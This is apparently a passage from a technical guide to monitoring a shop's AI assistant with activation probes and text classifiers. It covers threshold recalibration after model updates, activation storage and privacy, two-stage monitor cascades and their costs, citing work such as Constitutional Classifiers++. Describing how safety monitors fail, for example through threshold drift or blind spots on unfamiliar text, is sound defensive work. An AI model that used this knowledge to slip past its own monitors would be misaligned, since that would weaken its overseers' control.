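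As a hypothetical example, if calm messages' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same. But the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of calm messages exceed it. In 100,000 conversations, the shop would get about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

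The repair takes little work. The shop keeps a set of calm messages, runs them through the new model and moves the threshold until 1% of them score above it. In Shire and Kim's first nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels. The stored messages must be correctly labelled, however. When the researchers replaced 1% of the reference set with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A 1% threshold depends on the top 1% of scores, so ten wrongly labelled messages in a set of 1,000 can ruin it. The shop also needs some labelled angry messages to check that the probe still catches them.

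According to *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), retraining the probe on the new model is inexpensive and usually preferable if the original labelled texts are still available. Reusing an old probe makes more sense when the operator has deleted the texts or cannot share them.

The choice of token may affect how well a probe works on a new version of the model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for who wrote a text transferred between base and final versions of a model with little loss when they read tokens within the text, but less well when they read the position where the model forms its answer. If sentiment behaves the same way, a probe that reads the customer's emotion from their message will transfer better than one that reads the colon before the reply.

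Probes are harder to use on models that are still in training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes matched to a model in training fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. A shop that keeps fine-tuning its assistant on new conversations should test the probe on every version before using it.

### Storage and privacy

Activations take up far more space than text. At two bytes per number, one activation of 8,192 numbers takes up about 16 KB. Storing one layer's activations takes about 16 MB for a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1.6 terabytes for 100,000 such conversations. Storing all 80 layers would take 131 terabytes. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. At that rate, the 1.6 terabytes for one layer would cost under $40 a month.

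A monitor in use doesn't have to store activations at all, because it can update its score after each token and then discard the activation. Kramár and colleagues show that this works even for an attention probe's weighted average:

new average = old average + β × (new score − old average)

Here β is the new token's share of all the attention weight so far. For a plain average over n tokens, β is 1/n. If three tokens average 2 and the fourth scores 6, the new average is 2 + ¼ × (6 − 2) = 3. For each attention head, the software only has to store the current average and the total weight.

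Saving activations to disk can help during training, since the developer may want to try many probes on the same texts. Kramár and colleagues recommend it when the probe reads a single layer. For a later audit, the shop can keep the text and the old model's weights, then recompute the activations for the few conversations it needs.

Stored activations need the same protection as the conversations. Meyoyan and Del Corro advise restricting access to them and limiting how long they are kept. Deleting customers' messages but keeping the activations would not make the data anonymous, because researchers have reconstructed exact prompts from activations. A text classifier hosted by another company raises a different concern, because customers' messages leave the shop's systems.

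### Labels and explanations

Training costs differ less than running costs. McKenzie and colleagues needed up to two hours on one GPU to train a probe from saved activations, and about two hours on a faster GPU to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter classifier. For a shop, collecting good labels will probably take longer than either. Even a prompted language model needs labelled messages for testing. If the shop changes its definition of an angry customer, it must relabel messages before retraining a probe or fine-tuned classifier. With a prompted model, it can rewrite the instructions first and use the new labels only for testing.

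Working out why a monitor raised an alarm also takes staff time. A probe returns only a number, while a language model can describe the complaint and quote the relevant words, although its explanation may not be the real reason for its label. Meyoyan and Del Corro add that probes can fail without warning on kinds of text they have not seen, and that a dedicated guard model may remain necessary where threats change quickly.

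Showing reviewers the score of each token can help them recognise false alarms. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the probe labelled a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A reviewer who saw that word highlighted could quickly dismiss the alarm.

### Giving flagged conversations to a classifier

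In the earlier base-rate example, a probe flagged 1,089 of 100,000 conversations, but only 90 of those came from customers in serious distress. Suppose a text classifier now reads the 1,089 and keeps 95% of the true cases and 2% of the false ones:

true alarms: 90 × 0.95 = 85.5
false alarms: 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20
share correct: 85.5 / (85.5 + 20) ≈ 81%

At three minutes per alarm, the staff's work falls from 54 hours to a little over five, but the system now finds about 85 of the 100 customers instead of 90, because the classifier rejects four or five that the probe flagged. The classifier can't recover the ten that the probe missed, since it checks only what the probe flags.

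The calculation assumes that the monitors' errors are independent, meaning that the classifier is no more likely to flag a calm conversation if the probe has flagged it too. This is optimistic, as the order for a book about bereavement showed. If the classifier kept 20% of the probe's false alarms instead of 2%, only 30% of the final alarms would be correct. The shop should therefore measure the classifier's error rates on conversations that the probe has flagged, because rates from a random sample could be badly misleading.

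Because the classifier removes most false alarms, the probe can use a lower threshold than it could alone. If a lower threshold lets the probe catch 97 of the 100 customers, with a false positive rate of 5%, the classifier reads about 5,100 conversations and passes on 92 true alarms and 100 false ones. The shop finds six or seven more customers in distress and spends about four more hours on reviews, which many operators would accept.

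#### The saving in computation

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a two-stage monitor as

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first stage, C₂ is the cost of the second and f is the share of harmless conversations that reach the second. Harmful ones are too rare to affect the total much. With an f of 1%, the 8-billion-parameter classifier would cost about 0.1% as much as the assistant instead of 11%. With RoBERTa as the second stage, the saving would be at most 0.5% of the assistant's cost, which hardly justifies maintaining a probe as well.

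In their tests, using a probe as the first stage cut the cost of running a very large classifier by more than a factor of 10, without a significant loss of performance. The two stages together sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this was because the two monitors made different errors, so the probe screened out a larger share of the classifier's false alarms than of its correct alarms.

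That probe computed an exponential moving average, weighting the current token's score and the previous average equally, and took the highest value reached. If every token scores 0 except one that scores 1, the result is 0.5. Four consecutive scores of 1 give 0.94, so a sustained outburst counts for more than a stray token. The saving depends on the traffic, though. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on cyberattack requests, a similar probe flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts, which would send many prompts to the second stage unnecessarily.

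Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a production version that Anthropic built to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier design used a language model as the first stage. It cost a third as much as the second stage and passed on about 10% of the traffic, so the cost per exchange, in units of the second stage, was

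1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounted for 77% of that cost. In the final design, a linear probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% to a second stage, which combines another probe with a separate classifier. This reduces the cost to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it was.

The whole system costs over 40 times less than running one large classifier on every exchange, but a newer classifier and more efficient software had already cut the cost by a factor of three without the probe. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an older one, though a low flag rate alone is not evidence of accuracy.

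#### Deciding which conversations to pass on

Anthropic's first stage treats everything below its threshold as harmless. In the Gemini work, Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. They accept the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and send the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to Flash. They then gradually hand the prompts with the lowest and highest probe scores over to the probe, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per Flash call saved. Error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The shop could set its own weights by comparing three minutes of a reviewer's time with the harm of overlooking a customer in distress.

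The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash more than the best share of prompts made the results worse, so the probe was more accurate than Flash on the clearest cases. However, the error bars are wide, and the main results put the share of prompts that reached Flash at 8%, while an appendix puts it at about 3%. If all prompts were the same length, sending 8% to Flash would cut the cost by a factor of about 12, not 50. The evidence for a large saving is strong, but the fiftyfold figure is too uncertain for an operator to budget on.

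McKenzie and colleagues also send uncertain cases to a language model, but they count a case as uncertain when its probe score is close to the median. They then average the two monitors' scores. For detecting high-stakes conversations, this combination matched a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter classifier while running that classifier on only 40% of cases. Even a 1-billion-parameter classifier that was worse than the probe improved the result. The combination performed almost as well as the strongest model, a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama, with much less compute.

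The shop should not copy the median rule. The rule worked on test sets in which half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two groups. If only one customer in 1,000 is in distress, the median score comes from a calm conversation. Sending the middle 10% to the classifier would waste computation on calm customers and miss nearly everyone in distress, because their scores are at the top of the scale.

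All these designs save money by not running the classifier on every conversation. If missing a case would be very serious, the shop can run both monitors on everything and act when either raises an alarm. If the error rates are the same and the two monitors' errors are independent, together they would catch 99.5 of the 100 customers in distress but produce almost 3,000 false alarms. Reviewing those would take about 150 hours, so this only makes sense if the first response is automatic, such as offering the customer a link to a human adviser.

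### Choosing a monitor

The table assumes that the operator has tested each candidate on its own labelled conversations.

| Situation | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting complaints each week | Small text classifier | It is cheap, and polarity is a property of the text |
| The assistant runs on a closed model | Text classifier | The operator cannot obtain the activations |
| Checking every message live, with no room for a second model | Probe | It adds little time or memory if the software gives access to the activations |
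| Finding rare cases of distress for staff to review | Probe, then a capable language model | The second stage removes most false alarms at a low cost |
| Missing a case would be very serious | Both on every conversation | One monitor may catch what the other misses |
| Studying which emotion concept shapes the assistant's replies | Probe, with causal tests | The text may not show the influence |
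| The assistant's model changes every few weeks | Text classifier, or a probe with a new threshold after each update | An old threshold can multiply false alarms |
| Reviewers need a written reason for each alarm | Language model, alone or after a probe | A probe gives only scores |
| Stopping credits above $10 | Neither | A line of code can check the amount |
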